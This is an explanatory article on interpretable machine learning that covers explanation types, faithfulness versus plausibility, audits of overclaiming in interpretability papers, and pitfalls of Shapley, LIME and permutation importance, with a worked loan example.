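# Interpretable machine learning: where the field is heading, its common pitfalls and the danger of overclaiming

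## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

Interpretable machine learning is a field of computer science that tries to show people why a model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. Some models have few enough parameters to fit on an index card, but a large neural network can have billions, and nobody can work out the reason for an output by reading them. Banks, hospitals and courts use both kinds of model, and the people affected would like to know the reasons for their results. Many researchers use "explainable AI", or XAI, as a synonym for interpretable machine learning.

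A developer who wants an explanation can build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its decision rule directly. The developer can also train whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where they are feasible, but add that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no known readable version, so post hoc methods are often the only option.

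Both routes lead to an interpretability claim, which is a testable statement about how or why a model produces its outputs. These claims vary widely, and a single decision can illustrate most of the different kinds.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The bank refuses an applicant who earns 31,000 a year and spends 42 per cent of that on repaying debts.

If a bank's lending model is a short list of rules, the bank can show a rejected applicant the rule that applied, such as refusing anyone who earns less than 35,000 and spends more than 40 per cent of that on debt. The main attraction of readable models is that the model is its own explanation.

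Suppose instead that the bank uses a neural network, which scores every application from 0 to 100, and that the pass mark is 60. The average applicant scores 70, and she scores 54. A feature attribution divides this 16-point gap among the entries on her form. One popular method, the Shapley value, starts from the average applicant and reveals her real details one at a time. Suppose only her income and her debt share differ from the average. Revealing income first lowers the score from 70 to 64, and revealing the debt share then lowers it to 54, so income accounts for 6 points and debt for 10. In the opposite order, debt lowers the score from 70 to 66 and income lowers it to 54, so debt accounts for 4 points and income for 12. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all the orders, which is minus 9 for income and minus 7 for debt, adding up to minus 16. With ten features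 there are more than three million orders, so software usually has to estimate the average.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. They define it as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they think several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one, since she can change some facts about herself and not others. They want the applicant to understand the decision, have grounds to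 contest it, and know what to change next time, and they argue that none of this requires describing the inside of the model.

The bank might also point to similar past cases, such as three earlier borrowers who resembled her and failed to repay. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes finding such cases by comparing a network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute on the way to an output. The bank would look for the past applications whose activations are closest to hers. Lipton compares this to how doctors cite case studies to support a treatment.

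The bank could also have a language model write the reasons. If a language model made the decision, it can also produce a fluent paragraph about her debts, or a chain of thought, which is the steps it writes out before its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify chains of thought as post hoc explanations.

### Looking at the activations

The sixth kind of explanation comes from engineers who study the network's internal activations, and it has a vocabulary of its own.

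A probe is a small model that engineers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe on the loan network's middle layer can predict whether an applicant lives in a poor district, even though the form has no question about this, then that layer contains the information. The network may or may not use it to compute the score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Engineers look at which applications activate a given unit and try to name it, for example "irregular income".

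A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In the loan network, it might be the few dozen units that lower the score when the debt share is high.

Engineers can test such ideas by altering a component's activation and seeing how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation, while activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run. If copying one unit's activation from an accepted application raises the refused applicant's score from 54 to 61, that unit affects the score.

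These tools support claims of different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort them using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three questions: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to answer the next. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, which is a finding about association. An SAE gives one sparse description of the activations, and other descriptions might work equally well. Ablating a circuit shows more, namely that this particular ablation changes the model's behaviour on the inputs tested, but it does not show that the circuit is *the* mechanism.

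### Faithful or merely convincing

Any of the six explanations can be wrong about the model and still persuade people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person.

Suppose a different network marked the applicant down because of the branch where she applied. The bank writes its letters with a text generator trained on letters by human loan officers. Because the generator has learned what refusal letters sound like, it produces a letter that cites her debts. She finds this explanation sensible, but it is false. Lipton mentions a similar system, in which one model chose actions and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Nothing guaranteed that the description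 matched the first model's strategy.

An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. A printout of every parameter in the network is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. "You lost nine points because you filled in the form at three in the morning" wouldn't convince anyone either, even if that is exactly what the network computed. A reader would mistake the fault in the model for a fault in the explanation.

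For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, as when a judge reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also show that users' performance doesn't reveal whether an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, even though every highlight misdescribes the model. Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't work either, because someone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

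Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing the explanation against the model. They find that existing tests rest on one of three assumptions. Some researchers assume that two models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that a model uses similar reasoning for similar inputs with similar outputs. A third group deletes the top-ranked features and expects the output to change, which assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Hardly any real model fully satisfies these assumptions. An explanation simpler than the model also leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend measuring the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right standard for the bank. A counterfactual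 that holds for 97 out of 100 refused applicants is useful, provided that the bank has measured that rate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that faithfulness is not enough either, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful. For example, "Your score depends on your finances" is true of nearly every credit model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as something the explainer wants and calls pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue.

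### The model and the world

Suppose the bank in the counterfactual example uses the rule list. If the applicant's income entry rises to 35,000 while her debt share stays at 42 per cent, the rule no longer applies to her, so "4,000 more" is true of the model. But the debt share is debt divided by income, so a real pay rise would lower it too. If her repayments stayed at 13,020, a rise of 1,550 would bring the share down to 40 per cent and the bank would accept her. The 4,000 is the right figure for an auditor checking what the rule does with the income entry, but the applicant needs the 1,550 because she is wondering whether to ask for more hours at work.

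Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that the field keeps confusing questions about a model with questions about what it models. Researchers want explanations to be faithful, but few specify what they should be faithful to. His example is Jack, a patient with no symptoms whom an algorithm diagnoses with a rare disease. When Jack asks why, he may want to know what in the algorithm led to the diagnosis, which is the right question if he suspects that it discriminates against him. If he trusts the algorithm, he may instead want to know what in his body accounts for the disease. Engineers can investigate the algorithm by changing its inputs at will. Jack's body is much harder to experiment on, and changing one entry in his record may produce a description of a biologically impossible person.

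Confusing an explanation of a model with a fact about the world can be dangerous. Both Lipton and Watson retell the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma is a serious complication, but doctors gave these patients more aggressive treatment, which kept more of them alive. The model learned the lower death rate without accounting for the treatment. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of that model, but a hospital that took it for a fact about asthma and gave these patients lower priority would be withdrawing the care that had made their risk look low.

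*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives three criteria for judging an interpretation, which can help locate the error. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem at hand; a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want something different from the same genetic model. A claim about the model needs only descriptive accuracy, while a claim about the world needs predictive accuracy too. The pneumonia model, which predicted very well, shows that even both together do not establish a cause.

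### Several aims under one name

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) focus instead on the audience, defining interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Lipton had already argued in 2016 that "interpretability" refers to several different aims, and that papers were calling models interpretable without choosing among them.

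The researchers Lipton read wanted different things from interpretability: trust, hints about causes, some assurance that a model would still work in a new setting, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. He thought people voice all these wishes when a model's score on test data fails to capture something they care about.

Lipton also found that people meant different things by a transparent model. They might mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that every part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. The training procedure for a linear model, which adds up weighted features, is well understood. But a linear model with thousands of features takes too long for a person to work through, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. A linear model's weights can also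 mislead. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should choose a definition and then show that the model meets it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they have not fully specified the problem a model is meant to solve. A bank, for example, cannot list every way in which a credit model might discriminate, so it cannot test for each of them and inspects the model's reasons instead. They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. Nobody demands an explanation from a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

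They also complained that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and they asked for tests that match the claim. If a developer says that a tool helps loan officers catch bad refusals, the developer should give it to loan officers and count the bad refusals they catch. (They rank such tests by how closely the people and tasks resemble real use.)

Watson's second complaint, five years later, was about error rates. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Deborah Mayo that a claim is supported to the extent that it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. If an attribution tool names income as the main reason for a refusal, the relevant error rates are how often it names income when income made no difference and how often it misses a feature that did. Watson found that the most popular tools, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model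 around a single case, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, reported neither figure. He lists exceptions, among them "anchors", which are rules chosen to hold with at least a set probability for inputs near the case being explained.

### What a complete claim specifies

Put together, these demands come to four things that anyone making an interpretability claim should specify.

A claim that a model is interpretable needs to specify what is being explained (the model or the world, and which output or component) and for whom, since the auditor and the applicant needed different numbers from the same rule. It also needs to specify the range of inputs it covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's general patterns, from local ones, which give the reasons for one decision. Watson adds that local explanations seldom indicate how far "local" reaches,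 so the applicant cannot tell whether her explanation would still hold if she earned 500 more.

Last, the claim must be falsifiable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes three ways to test such claims. Mathematics can settle whether a model obeys a stated constraint, such as never lowering the score when income rises. Experiments can refute a claim that models of a certain form cannot do a certain task. User studies can refute a claim that a person can predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard for explanations that people intend to act on. For example, a translation system might make gender errors because it responds to gender directly or because it uses a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can be falsifiable and hold up when researchers repeat the analysis.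 To choose between them, researchers have to find unfamiliar text for which the two explanations predict different translations, and check which translation the system produces.

For the bank's auditors, a complete claim about the loan network might be, "For applicants who earn between 25,000 and 45,000, raising the income entry by 4,000 and changing nothing else raises the network's score by at least six points in 95% of cases." An auditor with access to the network and a few thousand old applications could test this in an afternoon.

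## How often do papers claim more than they tested?

The bank's auditors could test their claim in an afternoon because it named an input, an effect and a range of applicants. Researchers often publish vaguer claims, and three groups have tried to count how many come with a suitable test. Two looked for papers that lack a certain kind of test. The third compared individual claims with the experiments behind them. This comes closer to measuring overclaiming, which means stating a stronger conclusion about a model than the reported test supports.

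### Trying explanations out on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, asked how many researchers who promise understandable explanations have tested them with people. Working with a professional librarian, they built two searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. The first found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The second narrowed these to the 253 that also had a word like "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic and found some kind of human study in 128 of the rest, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory,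 her employer, that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

The 128 is a minimum. The team didn't score the other 18,001 papers, and the 0.7 per cent counts them all as untested because their titles and abstracts lacked a listed phrase. The list omits "participants" and "user study", the ordinary name for such a test, so a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study with 40 participants" would count as having no human test.

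The figure of 18,254 is also a doubtful denominator, because some of those papers make no claims about human understanding. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover a principle that experts can then check directly, and they guess that such papers are a small minority. The first search also misses common phrases such as "interpretable neural network", which contains neither "AI" nor "machine learning".

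Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the rate to only 7 per cent, but other counts suggest that the error could be larger. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. According to Suh and colleagues, that review covered 300 papers from top conferences and found tests with users in one out of five. A more recent count, described below, gives 11 per cent. Papers at selective conferences may well differ from the rest of Scopus, so the true rate for the wider literature remains unknown.

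Suh and colleagues also write that of every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans, fewer than eight offer evidence from people. They scored none of those papers, so their study can't support this claim, which is a small example of the overclaiming they set out to measure.

Their more reliable result comes from the 237 papers they read. The title or abstract of each suggested a test with people, but 109 of the papers (46 per cent) contained no such test. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed none. Others had compared the method's output with labels that people had written earlier, or had trained the model on data from people. Of the 128 papers that did include a test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.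 Others compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

### What 617 conference papers claimed to test

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to survey papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, at the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had Gemini pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. Gemini kept 617 and answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

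By Gemini's count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, while 11 per cent formally defined what the method was meant to achieve. Some 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent claimed to include a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked only what each paper claimed, because they did not trust a language model to judge the quality of a test. The 56 per cent therefore includes faithfulness tests of any quality.

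To check Gemini's accuracy, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, about one for every 500 Gemini answered, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). The sample is so small that the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Errors matter most when an answer is rare. If Gemini wrongly reported a user study in one of every 20 papers that had none, and missed no real ones, those mistakes would account for more than two-fifths of the 11 per cent.

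The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked the same questions of papers from two neighbouring fields, computer vision (CVPR) and language processing (ACL), they found user studies in just under 20 per cent of the papers in each. So the 11 per cent figure applies to one research community. Formal definitions were rare in the neighbouring fields too, appearing in none of the vision papers and about 4 per cent of the language papers.

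Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who use these methods, and analysed answers from the 34 of 43 respondents who had worked with post hoc explanations. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1 per cent) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. To judge whether explanations were correct, 15 had compared them with expert knowledge. Agreement with an expert is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a correct explanation of a model that reasons badly should look wrong to an expert. Twelve people had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Five had done no check, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

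Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, since a rough explanation can still point a programmer to a bug. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. Also, 24 of the 34 worked at universities. The 44.1 per cent figure shows that some experienced users have this difficulty, but not how common it is in banks or hospitals.

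Neither of these literature surveys measures overclaiming directly, which would require comparing each claim with its own evidence. A researcher who describes a component of a network and makes no claims about users, for example, doesn't need a user study.

### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues made that comparison using Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. They explain the rungs using the example of a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

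To study association, researchers record the activations *h* in one layer over many prompts and note whether the model refused each one (*y*). If knowing *h* changes the probability of a refusal, so that p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*), they can claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. They can't conclude from this that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be affecting both the activations and the answer.

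An intervention can rule that out. The researchers overwrite the layer's activations with a value they choose, run the rest of the network, and check whether the refusal rate changes. In Pearl's notation, the new rate is p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. If the rate differs from p(*y*), the researchers can conclude that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because another part of the network may also be able to produce refusals.

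Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, if someone has tricked a model into answering a particular harmful prompt, we can ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse. This kind of evidence supports the claim that the change would have caused a refusal on that run, but not that the same change would stop other tricks.

The second and third rungs are harder to tell apart for a network than for a patient, because an engineer can rerun a prompt with one activation altered, while a doctor can't rerun last week's illness without the drug. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires stating what stays fixed when one part changes. They leave open the question of when activation patching gives the same result as a true counterfactual. Most of the gaps they later found lie between these two rungs.

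### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They gave each claim two rungs, one of which depended on the method used. Probes went on the first rung, and ablation and patching on the second. Tests of whether a component is necessary, and proofs that a structure is unique, went on the third.

The other rung depended on the claim's wording. "Correlates with" and "predicts" went on the first rung, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method. For example, the gap is two rungs if a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" whether a noun is plural, and one rung if they patch some components and call them "the circuit".

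Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the first round of annotation with human oversight. It found a gap in 99 of the 185 claims it could score (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 63). Of these gaps, 76 were one rung wide and 23 were two rungs wide.

The interval does not account for disagreement between annotators, which was large. Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and codebook to seven language models. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34 per cent of the claims and Mistral Large in 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 42 per cent when given a single fixed prompt. For just under half of the claims, all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap. Their agreement about the methods met the threshold the researchers had set beforehand, but their agreement about the wording fell short.

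The share of claims with gaps depends heavily on how the word "encodes" is classified. The codebook puts it on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, the researcher with the plural nouns has no gap. In a milder correction, Joshi and colleagues no longer counted a gap in 12 claims where it rested only on a word like "the" or on a conventional verb, and the share fell to 47 per cent. The codebook also makes no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counts as "encodes", but this seems to matter less because the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 claims with gaps.

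Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how a reader could take the wording, and they ask people not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. In one paper they used to calibrate the annotators, researchers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm inside a network. The wording went beyond what the method supported, but several other groups had replicated the findings. The 50 papers were also not a random sample, and Joshi and colleagues have not published the list. The audit suggests that a literal-minded reader could take away too much from a large share of the papers' claims, perhaps between a third and two-thirds.

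In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten well-known papers, which they chose by hand, for stated identification assumptions. These are conditions that must hold before a result can single out one cause. Patching, for example, assumes that the new activation does not trigger another pathway that is normally inactive. A single coder found no section setting out such assumptions in any of the ten papers. Five papers treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as causal evidence in itself. Only two clearly distinguished such scores from causal evidence, and the main purpose of both was to expose faults in existing methods.

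Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again reported that none had a section on assumptions. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear. They also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say the first audit was too small and too selective to give a rate for the field, and the second adds little to it.

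### Why the wording outruns the tests

The audit by Joshi and colleagues found gaps in 53.3 per cent of the claims in abstracts and 52.9 per cent of those elsewhere. The similar rates are evidence against lack of space as a cause. If authors wrote "the circuit" in an abstract because they had no room for qualifications, and explained themselves later, gaps should be more common in abstracts.

Habit looks like a better explanation. Researchers borrowed verbs such as "encodes" and "performs" from neuroscience and engineering, where colleagues may understand them loosely, and "the circuit" can mean just the circuit they found. More exact wording is available, sometimes in the same paper. One paper says that a network "stores" facts, which goes beyond what its experiments showed, but elsewhere says that a component "mediates factual predictions", which the experiments support. The habit also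 varies with the kind of work. On average, 64 per cent of the claims in a circuit-discovery paper went beyond what the paper tested, against 35 per cent in an applied one. Engineers who put a probe into a product tend to report whether it works, and a sentence like "probes fail to generalise" doesn't have to describe what happens inside the network.

Many researchers also blame incentives that reward new methods. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas, who worked on the survey of 617 papers, recalls that he and his colleagues organised a workshop in 2023 specifically for practical applications, but few people submitted any. He writes that authors often justified new methods by their use in "high-stakes critical applications", but that he saw very few real demonstrations.

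*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) traces overblown claims to what AI researchers count as rigorous. It argues that the field mostly checks whether the mathematics is right and whether researchers compared their method with enough others on large enough benchmarks. A paper can meet that standard and still draw conclusions its results don't support. Olteanu and colleagues want reviewers to judge separately whether the results support the conclusions, which they call interpretative rigour.

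Corrections are hard to publish. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that failed replications, small counterexamples and negative results rarely amount to a paper. Researchers post them on forums and chat servers instead, where others may never see them. Peer review doesn't always catch the problem either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, until a third group showed that each was partly right and that the studies' methods had made their findings impossible to compare.

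These incentives are a plausible cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. The 77 per cent figure comes only from accepted papers, which none of these studies compared with rejected ones, so it may simply reflect what people submit. User studies are also slow and expensive, which Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest may deter machine learning researchers. The pressures also don't seem peculiar to interpretability. When Suh's team presented their results, researchers in medicine, privacy and security said their fields had the same problem, and a researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds.

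The last likely cause is reliance on selected examples. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers they reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, though that share was falling. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58 per cent of the papers, but they were often narrow. Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties that a good explanation might have, and 73 papers measured only one of them, often coherence. Coherence is how well an explanation fits what people already know and believe, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

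Examples can mislead even when no one lies. Suppose a method draws a heat map over each photograph to show which pixels affected a model's output, and the map looks sensible for 30 photographs out of 100. The researchers have room to print six. If they choose the six clearest, readers can't tell from those six whether the method worked on 30 photographs or all 100.

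## Why do feature attributions mislead?

Printing all 100 heat maps would remove the doubt about selected examples, but readers could still misunderstand every map. A heat map is a feature attribution, and its scores depend on choices that readers seldom see. These choices are easier to follow in a table of loan applications than in a photograph. Three common methods for such tables all change the inputs and record what happens to the output.

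### Three ways to score a feature

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst first measures the model's error on applications it wasn't trained on. She then shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets someone else's income but the rest of the form stays the same. She measures the error again, and the rise in error is the importance of income. Since the shuffle is random, she repeats it several times and takes the average. The average describes the model's performance over all the applications, so it doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

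LIME explains single decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) "in an interpretable and faithful manner". The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's form, for instance by adding random noise to each entry, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for a simple linear model *h* that gives similar outputs. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set out, it picks the *h* with the lowest value of

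Σ π(*x′*) [*f*(*x′*) − *h*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*h*)

In this formula, *f*(*x′*) is the real model's output for an altered copy *x′*, and π(*x′*) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original form. Ω(*h*) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in *h*. The weights in *h* are the explanation, so a large positive weight on income means the output tended to rise with income among the nearby copies. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

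Shapley values, which gave the refused applicant minus 9 for income and minus 7 for debt, average over every order in which features can be revealed. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's expected score when only the features in *S* are known, so the second bracket is how much that score changes when feature *i* is also known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each share is one half.

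Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula and proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one solution has a set of desirable properties. But the proof doesn't settle what *v*(*S*) should be. A model can't run on a form with blanks, so the software has to fill in the unknown entries. Conditional filling draws them from applicants who share the known values, while independent filling draws them from all applicants. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods give the same result only when the features are independent.

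### Two income fields that always agree

Suppose the applicant fills in one income field on the bank's form, *x*₁, and her employer fills in another, *x*₂. The two values always agree. The bank records each as the difference from the average income, in units of 10,000, so both have a mean of 0. An applicant who earns 10,000 more than average has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1.

The bank's model is *f* = *x*₁, which ignores the employer's figure, *x*₂. Her score is 1 and the average is 0, so there is one point to divide between the two features. A second model, *g* = *x*₁ + 100(*x*₁ − *x*₂), gives every real applicant the same score as *f*, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always zero for them.

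| Known fields | *f*, conditional | *f*, independent | *g*, conditional | *g*, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Only *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −100 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of *x*₁ and *x*₂** | **0.5 and 0.5** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0.5** | **101 and −100** |

With conditional filling, each field determines the other. Whichever comes first raises the expected score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each field gets half a point when averaged over the two orders. With independent filling, the employer's figure isn't used to fill in *x*₁, so under *f* it gets no credit in either order.

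For *g*, independent filling gives attributions of 101 and −100. To get the 101, the software combined her own figure of 1 with employers' figures that average 0. It therefore ran the model on people whose two income figures differ, although no such person has ever applied.

The other two methods have the same problem. Suppose incomes have a variance of 1 and the outcome the bank wants to predict is exactly *x*₁. Shuffling *x*₁ raises the mean squared error of *f* from 0 to 2 and that of *g* from 0 to 20,402. Shuffling *x*₂ doesn't change the error of *f* but raises that of *g* to 20,000. If LIME adds noise to the two fields separately and the penalty leaves both in its explanation, it gives them weights close to 101 and −100 for *g*.

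Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling using an example close to *f*, with two yes-or-no features. They object that conditional filling gives credit to an input that the model ignores. The guarantee that an irrelevant feature gets zero still holds, but it applies to *v*, which *x*₂ does affect under conditional filling. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, and an analyst can set any of them to any value, however incomes behave in the world. They also note that Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional filling and used independent filling only as an easier-to-compute approximation. On their view, the approximation was correct, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional version were making it worse.

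That is persuasive if the aim is to find out what the program does with each field. The figures 101 and −100 then describe *g* fairly, and they are useful if the fields can ever differ. If the employer mistyped her 1 as 1.1, her score would stay at 1 under *f* but drop to −9 under *g*. But an applicant who took 101 as the effect of earning more would be badly wrong, because a real pay rise changes both fields and adds one point for every 10,000 under either model.

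Conditional filling suits someone who wants to know which facts about real applicants help predict their scores. The half point for *x*₂ is correct in that sense, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that *f* uses the employer's figure. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers want a method to credit features that influence a model only indirectly. For example, an auditor who suspects that postcode stands in for ethnicity might want ethnicity to get an attribution even though it isn't on the form. The paper also notes that conditional filling requires a further model of how the features relate, which can itself be wrong.

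*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the unknown features respond as they would if someone really changed the known ones. The analyst then has to know what causes what, and the method can still produce impossible applicants. If the employer copies the figure that the applicant supplies, changing *x*₁ changes *x*₂ but not the reverse, and the causal Shapley values for *g* are 51 and −50.

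### Mistakes with known remedies

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes common mistakes with these methods and suggests remedies. One mistake is to assume that any importance score suits any purpose. Molnar and colleagues trained a model to predict a random number from 20 other random numbers. Permutation importance on new data was about zero for every feature, because none of them improved the model's predictions. SHAP gave the features substantial scores, because the model still used them to make its predictions. Both results were correct, but they measured different things. Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to state what they want to know before they choose a method.

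The random-number model also shows that when a model does not generalise, meaning that it fits its training data but fails on new cases, its explanation may be faithful to the model and still reveal nothing about the world. Another simulation compared a linear model that was too simple for the data, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that had partly memorised its training data, and a third model that fitted well. Only the plots of the well-fitting model came close to the true relationships. The remedy is to measure a model's error on new data before interpreting it.

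Analysts should first check whether features depend on each other, as the two income fields do. The usual correlation coefficient can miss this dependence. For example, if a feature's values are spread symmetrically around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the feature completely determines the square. Molnar and colleagues recommend using at least one measure that also detects such curved relationships.

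They then suggest interpreting dependent features together. This works well in the loan example. If the analyst shuffles the two income fields as a pair, each applicant gets another real person's two matching figures, and the error rises to 2 for both *f* and *g*. But she needs a sensible way to group the features, which is easy for two income fields and much harder for 1,800 smartphone measurements.

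Another option is conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values for the other features. In the loan example, it gives both fields a score of zero because each adds nothing once the other is known. Conditional Shapley values instead give each field half the credit. So an analyst who knows only that a score is "conditional" can't tell whether a zero means the feature is useless or that another feature carries the same information.

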